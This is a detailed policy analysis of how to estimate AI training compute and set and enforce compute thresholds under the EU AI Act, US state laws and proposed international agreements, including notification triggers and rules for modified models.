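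Newer attention designs need their own formulas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses its record of earlier tokens, and many of its layers compare each token with only a selection of them. With a million tokens of context, it uses 27 per cent of the computation per token of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. If a treaty fixed one formula for attention, that formula would soon be wrong for some models.

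Frozen parameters, which a developer leaves unchanged during part of the training, also lower the count. When Meta added image recognition to Llama 3, it trained the new parts and froze the language model's parameters. The software doesn't need to calculate how a frozen parameter should change, which saves two of the six operations. Erben and colleagues give the number of operations per token as 2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 90 billion of them frozen, that is 420 billion operations per token instead of 600 billion. This estimate can still be too high, because frozen layers that come before all the trainable ones need no backward pass.

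### Operations repeated or skipped

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, or a third more. Meta avoided this recalculation for sequences of 8,000 tokens.

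The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude the repeated work from the total, but counters inside the chips would record all eight operations. An inspector would therefore find a count 33 per cent higher than a truthful declaration, and would need the developer's training software or settings to explain the difference.

Some chips can also skip operations. Nvidia supports a pattern in which half of the parameters in each small group are zero, and the chip saves time by not multiplying them. Erben and colleagues count only operations on the non-zero parameters. For a hardware-based estimate, they use the peak speed for this pattern, which is up to twice the ordinary peak speed. A treaty that referred only to a chip's "peak FLOP/s" would let each side choose between the two speeds.

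The results for Llama 3.1 405B are as follows.

| Method | What it includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count, *Checkmate* | Three phases of pre-training | 3.49 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count, Erben and colleagues | Adds attention, with some long sequences | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at Meta's measured speeds | 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip | 4.2 to 4.8 × 10^25 |
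| Hardware, at peak speed | No allowance for utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 |

At 400 trillion FLOP/s, the hardware-based estimate is 17 per cent above the simple formula. Attention accounts for about 7 percentage points of the gap. Hardware failures interrupted the run about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by about 1 per cent. The rest may come from chip hours spent on other work, such as fine-tuning, or from periods when the chips ran below the speeds Meta reported. Meta could probably determine the cause from its logs.

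### The same chip hours at two number formats

Computers can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

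The format makes no difference to an architecture-based estimate. It does affect a hardware-based one, because it determines the peak speed. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example, since its developer did much of the training arithmetic in 8-bit format. In its technical report on the model, DeepSeek (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip hours for pre-training. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections but the same peak speed. The formula gives

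6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Dividing the run's total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds gives an average of about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 35 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, but only 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak of about 1,979 trillion. Either percentage gives the right total if the developer multiplies it by the matching peak. An inspector who assumed a normal utilisation of 35 per cent but applied it to the 8-bit peak would estimate 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct amount.

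DeepSeek-V3's training mixed number formats, so neither format's peak speed is quite right. Suppose a chip performs half its operations in 16-bit arithmetic and half in 8-bit. The 16-bit half takes twice as long, so the chip spends two-thirds of its time at the lower peak. Its average peak is then about 1,320 trillion FLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would give 1,480 trillion. The Commission explains how to average across different types of chip, weighted by the number of each, but does not address a single chip that switches between formats.

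When tasks in different number formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming that all of them use the smallest format, though they accept that this may overestimate total compute. This is a cautious choice for a regulator, but a state that had to declare runs it considered well below the threshold might see it as a penalty for efficient training.

DeepSeek-V4 further complicates the choice of peak because it stores many of its parameters in 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek says that current hardware does this no faster than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but that future chips could in theory be a third more efficient. The correct peak would then depend on the chip as well as the format. DeepSeek also compares its models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which convert operations to their 8-bit equivalent. A declaration that used such a figure would be in a different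 unit from the Commission's.

### Energy savings are not operation counts

Erben and colleagues depart from equal counting in their treatment of BitNet, a design in which each parameter takes only one bit and stands for +1 or −1. Multiplying by such a parameter can at most change a number's sign, so the chip only has to add or subtract. They cite energy figures of 7.66 picojoules for the arithmetic in a conventional 16-bit model and 0.20 picojoules in BitNet, a ratio of about 38. They then divide the usual six operations by this ratio and propose

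training compute ≈ 0.16 × parameters × tokens.

The result measures electricity use rather than the number of operations, and an addition counts as one operation however little energy it uses. Removing the multiplications reduces the forward pass from two operations per parameter to one, and also halves the count for the part of the backward pass that uses the one-bit parameters. The rest of the backward pass, which calculates how the parameters should change, still multiplies ordinary numbers and takes two operations per parameter. A direct count is therefore about four operations per parameter and token, or 25 times the proposed figure.

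The proposed factor also varies with the energy measurement. BitNet's reported savings range from 8.8-fold to 38.8-fold, which would give factors from 0.68 down to 0.15 for the same kind of training. Erben and colleagues describe 0.16 as an estimate for inference, although the factor of 6 it replaces covers training. Their main text recommends counting the operations actually performed, which is the better method. Under the 0.16 formula, a laboratory could report 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that comes to 10^26 under the standard formula.

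### How far the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so they would differ by a factor of about 2.1 for a model one standard deviation above the average. They also cite work from 2022 that found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses.

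The comparison may make the methods look more reliable than they are. It covers only models whose developers disclosed the necessary details. Where a developer calculated utilisation from an operation count, the two estimates were bound to agree. There is also no exact total to check the estimates against. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximations, because software and chip design affect which operations a chip performs.

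The Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 30 per cent margin around 3.8 × 10^25 gives a range from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which covers every estimate in the table except the one at peak speed. The margin is realistic, but it matters close to a threshold. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same margin around the pre-training estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 gives a range from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. The Commission does not specify in its annex on estimation which end of such a range decides whether a model is over the threshold.

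### Reporting both estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, which lets a regulator look for signs of misreporting. They prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals less about the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture-based method more precise. Checking compute against a threshold requires a single figure, for which Erben and colleagues propose the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product).

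In a geometric mean, an estimate that is double the true value and one that is half the true value cancel out. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each, which makes it a fair compromise but not necessarily a more accurate figure. If one estimate is correct and the other is 40 per cent too high, the mean is 18 per cent too high.

Now suppose that a developer's hardware records give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model's architecture gives 0.8 × 10^25. The geometric mean is

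√(1.2 × 10^25 × 0.8 × 10^25) ≈ 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP,

just under the EU's threshold. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 0.96 × 10^25. The ordinary average is exactly 10^25, and this would not trigger the Act's presumption either, since the presumption applies only above that number. By all three averages the model escapes, although one of the two estimates is 20 per cent over the threshold.

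Averaging also gives developers a reason to understate whichever figure is harder to check. A training run with a hardware-based estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 drops out of scope if the developer reports an architecture-based figure of 0.71 × 10^25. The two differ by slightly less than a factor of two, which would not look unusual. For the reference case, the parties would do better to keep the two estimates separate and require a declaration if either one passes the threshold.

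### Settling the conventions in advance

Much of the disagreement over Llama 3.1 405B comes from choices about what to count, which negotiators can settle before any run begins. When a run ends, its developer knows the number of parameters and tokens almost exactly. For the reference case, a technical annex could fix the following:

- Every operation counts once, whether integer or floating-point and whatever its number format.
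- An agreed list gives the peak speed of each type of chip in each format, without any gain from skipped zeros. Runs that mix formats use an average weighted by time.
- Utilisation means counted operations divided by that peak. Repeated operations do not count, and attention counts only for comparisons that the model uses.
- The margin is 30 per cent for a planned run and 5 per cent for a finished one, if the developer supplies its operation count.
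- A declaration is due if the upper end of the range passes 10^26 FLOP.

The 5 per cent margin is hard to meet, and the parties would need to test it on real training runs before relying on it. It applies only to the architecture-based estimate, because chip records are unlikely to be that precise.

The last item has the largest effect. With a 30 per cent margin, planned runs of about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP or more would need a declaration. That is acceptable in the reference case, where the threshold is only a first filter. If the agreement instead banned runs above the threshold, the same rule would forbid some runs that were actually below it, and governments would have good reason to insist on a narrower margin.

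## Fixed compute thresholds in law and in proposed agreements

American states have put the reference case's threshold of 10^26 FLOP into law. Other laws and proposals use thresholds from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and the consequences of crossing one range from extra paperwork to a ban.

### Numbers in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

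Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft used 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Businesses that modify someone else's model can also take on duties. For systemic-risk models, the law firm Pinsent Masons puts the threshold for these duties at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

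In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) told companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure and unit, and New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

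| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Helps classify a model as general-purpose, which brings documentation duties | In use, but not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, notification and safety duties | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
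| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, plus a safety framework if the developer's revenue is above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and transparency duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's 10^25 rule is the closest to the reference case, because SB 53 does not require developers to notify the state before a training run.

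How long a threshold lasts depends partly on the kind of law that contains it. A new president could cancel the executive order with a signature. The European Commission can rewrite its own guidelines and can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of an EU law without a full legislative process. Only the legislature can change the threshold in SB 53.

### Numbers in proposed agreements

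*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. Four name a compute threshold: the plan by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and do not specify a threshold.

| Proposal (all 2025) | Lower threshold | Prohibition |
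|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |

The compute thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the ban were set at 10^27 FLOP, a developer could use up to 26 times as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

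The hardware needed differs just as much. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, about the speed Meta achieved, one H100 performs 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. In that time, a developer would need about three H100s to reach 10^22 FLOP, 320 to reach 10^24, 3,200 to reach 10^25 and 320,000 to reach 10^27. Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP would therefore affect many university groups, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP would affect only the owners of the largest clusters.

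The thresholds differ so much because the rules have different purposes. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would license large runs and ban only enormous ones, which lets developers build stronger models under supervision. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody knows how little compute superintelligence might take with better algorithms, and banning runs above a very low threshold leaves a margin for that uncertainty. Such a ban would also forbid training models no stronger than ones already in wide use. Negotiators should check that they share a document's purpose before borrowing its threshold.

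Without the separate limit on post-training, a ban on new large runs would still let developers keep improving the many models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If post-training made up 20 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, including the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, on which it was built, then post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the proposed limit. Preference tuning raised Tülu 405B's scores with only 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a two-hundredth of the limit.

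A separate limit also makes the boundary between phases a legal question. Suppose a developer adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model. This breaks the limit if it counts as post-training, so the developer has a reason to call it further pre-training. Miotti and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however much compute it uses. Their rule would cover cases like Tülu's, but an inspector would have to test the model to apply it.

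### The case for a number that does not change

The argument for a fixed number has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can tell before a run whether the rule will apply.
2. The same number applies to every developer and every state.
3. A number is harder to reinterpret than a word such as "frontier" or "dangerous".
4. Therefore, governments that distrust each other can check compliance without first agreeing on which models are dangerous.

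Predictability is the strongest of these points. Erben and colleagues put the length of a large training run at two to six months, and infrastructure planning can begin up to a year before that. If a ban's threshold could change during a run, a lawful project might become a violation after the developer had spent tens of millions of dollars on it. Even if the rule only required declaration, a state could blame a missing declaration on confusion about the current threshold.

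Whether a fixed threshold treats developers equally is more debatable. A developer with better algorithms can build a stronger model with 10^26 FLOP than a less skilled competitor can, so the same compute limit allows different levels of capability. In a treaty, it would favour whichever state was ahead in algorithms. Some lawmakers don't want identical duties for all developers. SB 53, for example, puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million.

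The third premise holds only if the parties also fix the inclusion rule and the estimation method. Otherwise they could keep the threshold at 10^26 for years and still differ by a factor of 540 on how much compute a run like AlphaGo Zero's used.

With those in place, the conclusion follows. It is a substantial advantage for the reference case, but it concerns only whether the parties can check the rule, not what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do.

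### How the meaning of a fixed number changes

Better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range from five to 14 months. After two years of halving every eight months, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken

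10^26 × 2^(24/8) = 8 × 10^26 FLOP

at the start. The range gives a factor between about 3 and 28. The estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, so it is only a rough guide to practical abilities in 2026. Erben and colleagues consider good evidence at the largest scale prohibitively expensive to collect. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which makes a steady yearly correction unreliable.

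As training budgets grow, more models pass a fixed threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold that only a few leading models passed in one year will include many ordinary models a few years later. Regulators then have more models to assess, and a smaller share of them are at the frontier.

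These trends call for opposite corrections. EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. If compute has since grown fourfold a year, a threshold that kept the same distance from the largest runs would now be

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the purpose was instead to cover every model with the capabilities that 10^25 FLOP could produce in 2023, and the compute required has halved every eight months, the threshold would now be

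10^25 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two results differ by a factor of more than 1,400. Both extend trends beyond the years researchers measured, but the gap would still be wide even if the trends were much slower. Which correction to make depends on what the rule is for, so better data on AI progress cannot settle the choice.

Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to find roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. When a capability later takes little compute to reach, they would rely mainly on other regulation, since lowering the threshold could bring in large numbers of old models. They add that a capability may become less risky as society builds defences against it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue instead that in agreements meant to prevent catastrophe, the threshold has to fall to keep covering dangerous capabilities. Each position suits its purpose. The reference case is closer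 to that of Erben and colleagues, because its main benefit is warning of a rival's largest projects.

Computation at inference is harder to correct for, as AlphaGo Zero again shows. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that the same trained DeepMind network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A player rated 2,130 points below an opponent has almost no chance of winning. Both versions had the same training compute, so all of the difference came from computation after training.

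Search improves play in Go unusually much, and the gain for a language model depends on the task and on how much compute the user uses for each question. Negotiators therefore have no single rate for converting inference compute into training compute that they could write into a threshold. Erben and colleagues make a related point about post-training that needs little compute. If developers kept improving old base models this way, a regulator could cover the results only by lowering the threshold so far that it also covered many other models.

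### How many models have passed 10^25

In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the European Commission to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought 10^25 would include previous-generation models that probably posed no systemic risk. A threshold that followed the largest runs would be about as high, since fourfold annual growth turns 10^25 into 8 × 10^25 in 18 months.

One paper projected how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates and two projection methods, the uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator could assess 25 models carefully but not 2,007, so the projection was of little use for deciding how many staff to hire.

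Reported counts are much closer to the bottom of that range. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch AI. A month later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) also cited Epoch and gave more than 30, but labelled its own evidence as weak. The number of models is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so the counts probably used different criteria. Neither is reliable enough to set policy by. The total also depends on whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model, which matters because developers update their models often.

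Around the time the guidelines appeared in July 2025, Epoch had identified at least 201 models at the lower threshold of 10^23 and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

If only a few dozen models are above 10^25, the argument from overload is weaker than it looked in 2025. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also have a drawback. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is borderline today, would fall far below it, and the Commission would have to designate the model individually if it saw a systemic risk.

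The Commission has considered changing the threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that it planned to brief member states in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) mentioned a delegated act tentatively scheduled for 2026.

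By April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). As of early December, the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

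Wherever the threshold is set, the EU relies on developers to report when they pass it. In a November open letter, civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about their compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Ways to revise the number

Scheduled reviews keep most of the predictability of a fixed threshold. At each review, the regulator has to allow for compute growth until the next one. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, Erben and colleagues would allow for a doubling over six months, which matches the square root of the annual factor. They also suggest publishing non-binding projections so that developers can plan. The main weakness is that developers know the review dates, so they can rush to start a run before a review if they expect a lower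 threshold, or wait if they expect a higher one.

California has a weaker version of this system. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

A formula could instead link the threshold to the largest known run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This needs no negotiation, but Erben and colleagues point out that developers would find it hard to plan and could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The formula also doesn't account for better algorithms. If the largest runs stopped growing, the threshold would stay the same while models just below it continued to improve.

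In an agreement between rival states, a threshold tied to the largest declared run would be easy to exploit. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of that run. If the largest declared run is 10^27 FLOP, a state could announce a run of 10^28, which would raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, and then train several models just below the new threshold without declaring them. The parties could reduce this risk by counting only finished runs that inspectors had checked, or by using the trend across many runs, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Either way, the threshold would determine which runs states must declare while also depending on what they declare.

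The remaining option is to let an expert body change the number whenever new evidence justifies it. Erben and colleagues lean towards this in their main analysis, because a permanent regulator would build expertise and could respond quickly to a breakthrough. In their summary, they recommend reviews twice a year, and they regard the two approaches as complementary. A permanent body would need money and skilled staff, and its power to change the number would leave developers with more uncertainty. Companies could also time their disclosures to influence its decisions.

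This suits the EU better than a treaty, because the EU already has a regulator with legal power to act. Two rival governments are unlikely to let outside experts change a limit on their AI programmes against their wishes. If both had a veto, the experts could only advise. For the reference case, the joint secretariat could publish the evidence each year and leave the decision to the two governments. Any new limit would apply only to runs that start at least six months later.

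The parties would also have to decide what happens when they can't agree on a new threshold. In the reference case, the old one should stay. As budgets grow, more runs would need a declaration, which adds some paperwork, but the largest projects would still be declared. A ban on dangerous capabilities needs a threshold that falls by default, because a fixed one would allow stronger models every year. It could fall on a set schedule unless both governments agreed to pause it.

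A falling threshold would soon become difficult to enforce. If a ban started at 10^25 FLOP and its threshold halved every eight months, the threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP in a little over two years. A thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site of that size is much harder to tell from an ordinary building than a site with 10,000 H100s.

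## When a training run becomes reportable

A threshold determines which runs a developer must declare, and a compute event triggers the duty to declare them. To define a compute event, the parties must agree on what has to happen, who has to know about it, and when the time allowed for declaring the run begins.

### Three possible triggers

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model for 120 days on 30,000 H100s, in a 16-bit format and at 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster performs about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run will take 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP and pass the reference case's threshold on day 98.

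If the plan is the trigger, the laboratory declares the run before it starts. If the trigger is actual compute passing 10^26 FLOP, and the laboratory has two weeks to report, the declaration can arrive as late as day 112, when only eight days of training remain. If the trigger is completion, the declaration can arrive as late as day 134, when the rival state already faces a finished model.

The later triggers are more certain, because by day 98 the laboratory can read the total from its logs. A declaration based on a plan may turn out to be wrong. For example, the laboratory might abandon the run after three weeks, well short of the threshold. This error does little harm, because the laboratory can withdraw the declaration.

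Runs that are extended after they start are a bigger problem. With a 30 per cent margin, a laboratory that plans to use 7 × 10^25 FLOP has an upper estimate of 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, so it does not have to declare the run. If early results are good and it extends the run by half, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The agreement therefore needs a second trigger for the decision to extend a run, and a third for when the logged total crosses the threshold, in case nobody updated the plan.

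It is also unclear when a company counts as knowing that a run will pass the threshold. An engineer may realise it in March, while the managers approve the chips in April. If the duty to report depended on what the company knew, inspectors would have to reconstruct conversations. Approving a training plan or assigning a cluster to it is a better trigger, because either leaves a dated record.

### What a developer knows, and when

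Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer's knowledge of a run becomes firmer.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback for notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimate still uncertain |
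| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed resources | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute | Developer has already committed the resources |
| Completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for prevention |

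Scaling experiments are smaller trial runs that help a developer predict how a large training run will behave. Erben and colleagues recommend notification after these experiments, when the developer commits its resources to the large run. By then the developer can reliably estimate the compute the run will need but has not yet used most of it.

The study's dates for this point are inconsistent. Its table gives days to two weeks before training, but its summary recommends notifying when compute allocation is final, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". The summary also suggests that developers become sufficiently certain one to three weeks ahead. Erben and colleagues warn that timelines vary between companies and that little about them is public. A regulator can tolerate this range, but a rival state would not know whether to expect a month's warning or almost none.

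A treaty could avoid relying on these estimates by fixing a minimum wait, such as 14 days, between declaration and the start of training. Some developers would have to declare while their scaling experiments were still under way, or delay the training run. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, two weeks of the example cluster's time would cost about $10 million. The loss would be smaller if the laboratory used the chips for inference or experiments while it waited.

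A regulator can't learn much about risk from the first notice, because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore propose a more detailed submission after training and another once the developer has finalised the model. Early notice still gives the regulator time to prepare. A regulator that needs four weeks to set up its tests must hear about the model at least four weeks before completion, so in the 120-day example a notice on day 112 would be too late.

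Developers can go from idea to training much faster with large-scale post-training, because they reuse an existing architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments. A fixed waiting period would still work, but it would delay these projects more in proportion to their length.

### Two weeks under Article 52

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". This year's amendments did not change the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

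The European Commission's guidelines explain "known" by noting that developers plan large runs and allocate compute in advance, so they should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, they have two weeks to notify. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

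A developer may also have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The guidelines don't define this phrase as a probability, so a developer that sees a 40 per cent chance could argue that it does or doesn't have to notify. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to set clear standards for "reasonable certainty". The reference case avoids this judgement by using the upper end of the estimate.

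A large cluster can also do a lot of training in two weeks. If the example laboratory completes its estimate two days before training starts, the final deadline falls on day 12 of the run, two days after the model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The requirement to notify "without delay" should bring the notice forward, but Article 52 does not make the developer wait for the Commission before training. Late notice is less of a problem for the EU, which regulates models placed on its market, than for two states that want warning of each other's projects.

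If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that does notify can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using forecast test results if necessary. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Erben and colleagues expect this will be hard to argue before the model exists.

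### What counts as one run

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run. Any later development by the same developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A developer therefore can't reset the compute count by renaming an updated version.

This reading also covers pauses. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stops for four months, then resumes from the saved parameters and uses another 5 × 10^25. Neither period passes 10^26 FLOP, but the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26. Once the laboratory has approved the second period, the declaration should be due before training resumes.

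Treating every restart as a new run would be unworkable. With 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. If each failure interrupted training, a 90-day project would count as more than 4,000 separate runs, all far below the threshold.

Continuous training has no clear start or end, because the developer keeps updating the model as new data arrives. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a developer commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period. At 2 × 10^24 FLOP a week, for example, a new model would reach 10^26 FLOP in 50 weeks. Notice would be due at the start if the period were a year, but not until week 24 if it were 26 weeks. The parties would also need a rule for later notices, perhaps one for each further 10^26 FLOP, because otherwise a single notice would cover unlimited training.

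The Commission's broad idea of a model is less helpful when a developer makes several versions from one base. In the earlier example of one base with a coding copy and a biology copy, the guidelines appear to treat both copies as part of one model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the laboratory never merges them. Yet each copy has had only 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training. For a treaty, it makes more sense to track each set of parameters separately and count only the compute that produced it.

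Work spread over several sites is easier to count, since the developer can add up the compute from each. When several firms are involved, it is less clear who must declare. Under the guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed for it, the provider (the party with legal responsibility) is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. In a treaty, that could leave each partner expecting another to file. To avoid this, the coordinator could file the main declaration while every partner files a short notice giving its own share and naming the coordinator. A missing notice would then be easy to spot, at least if one partner had filed.

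### Training someone else's model

The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning must therefore notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. A company that adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has neither obligation, even though that amount exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model trained from scratch.

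The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The compute needed to train on a given amount of extra text rises roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters. A fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The company that added 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would then be well over the limit, only because the original developer had not disclosed its figure.

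In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Some much larger changes would also stay below it. If post-training took 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, as estimated, it used 25 per cent as much compute as training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. A separate company that did the same work on DeepSeek-V3 would not have become a provider under the rule.

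The rule can also give different results for the same total:

- A company starts with a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is 37.5 per cent, so the company becomes the provider of a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify the Commission.
- Another company starts with 9 × 10^24 and adds 2 × 10^24. Its total is also 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22 per cent, so neither it nor the original developer appears to owe a notification.

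The one-third limit is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the second model. But it would first have to learn that the model existed. Erben and colleagues propose a better test, which requires notification once it is reasonably certain that the original training and the addition together will pass the threshold.

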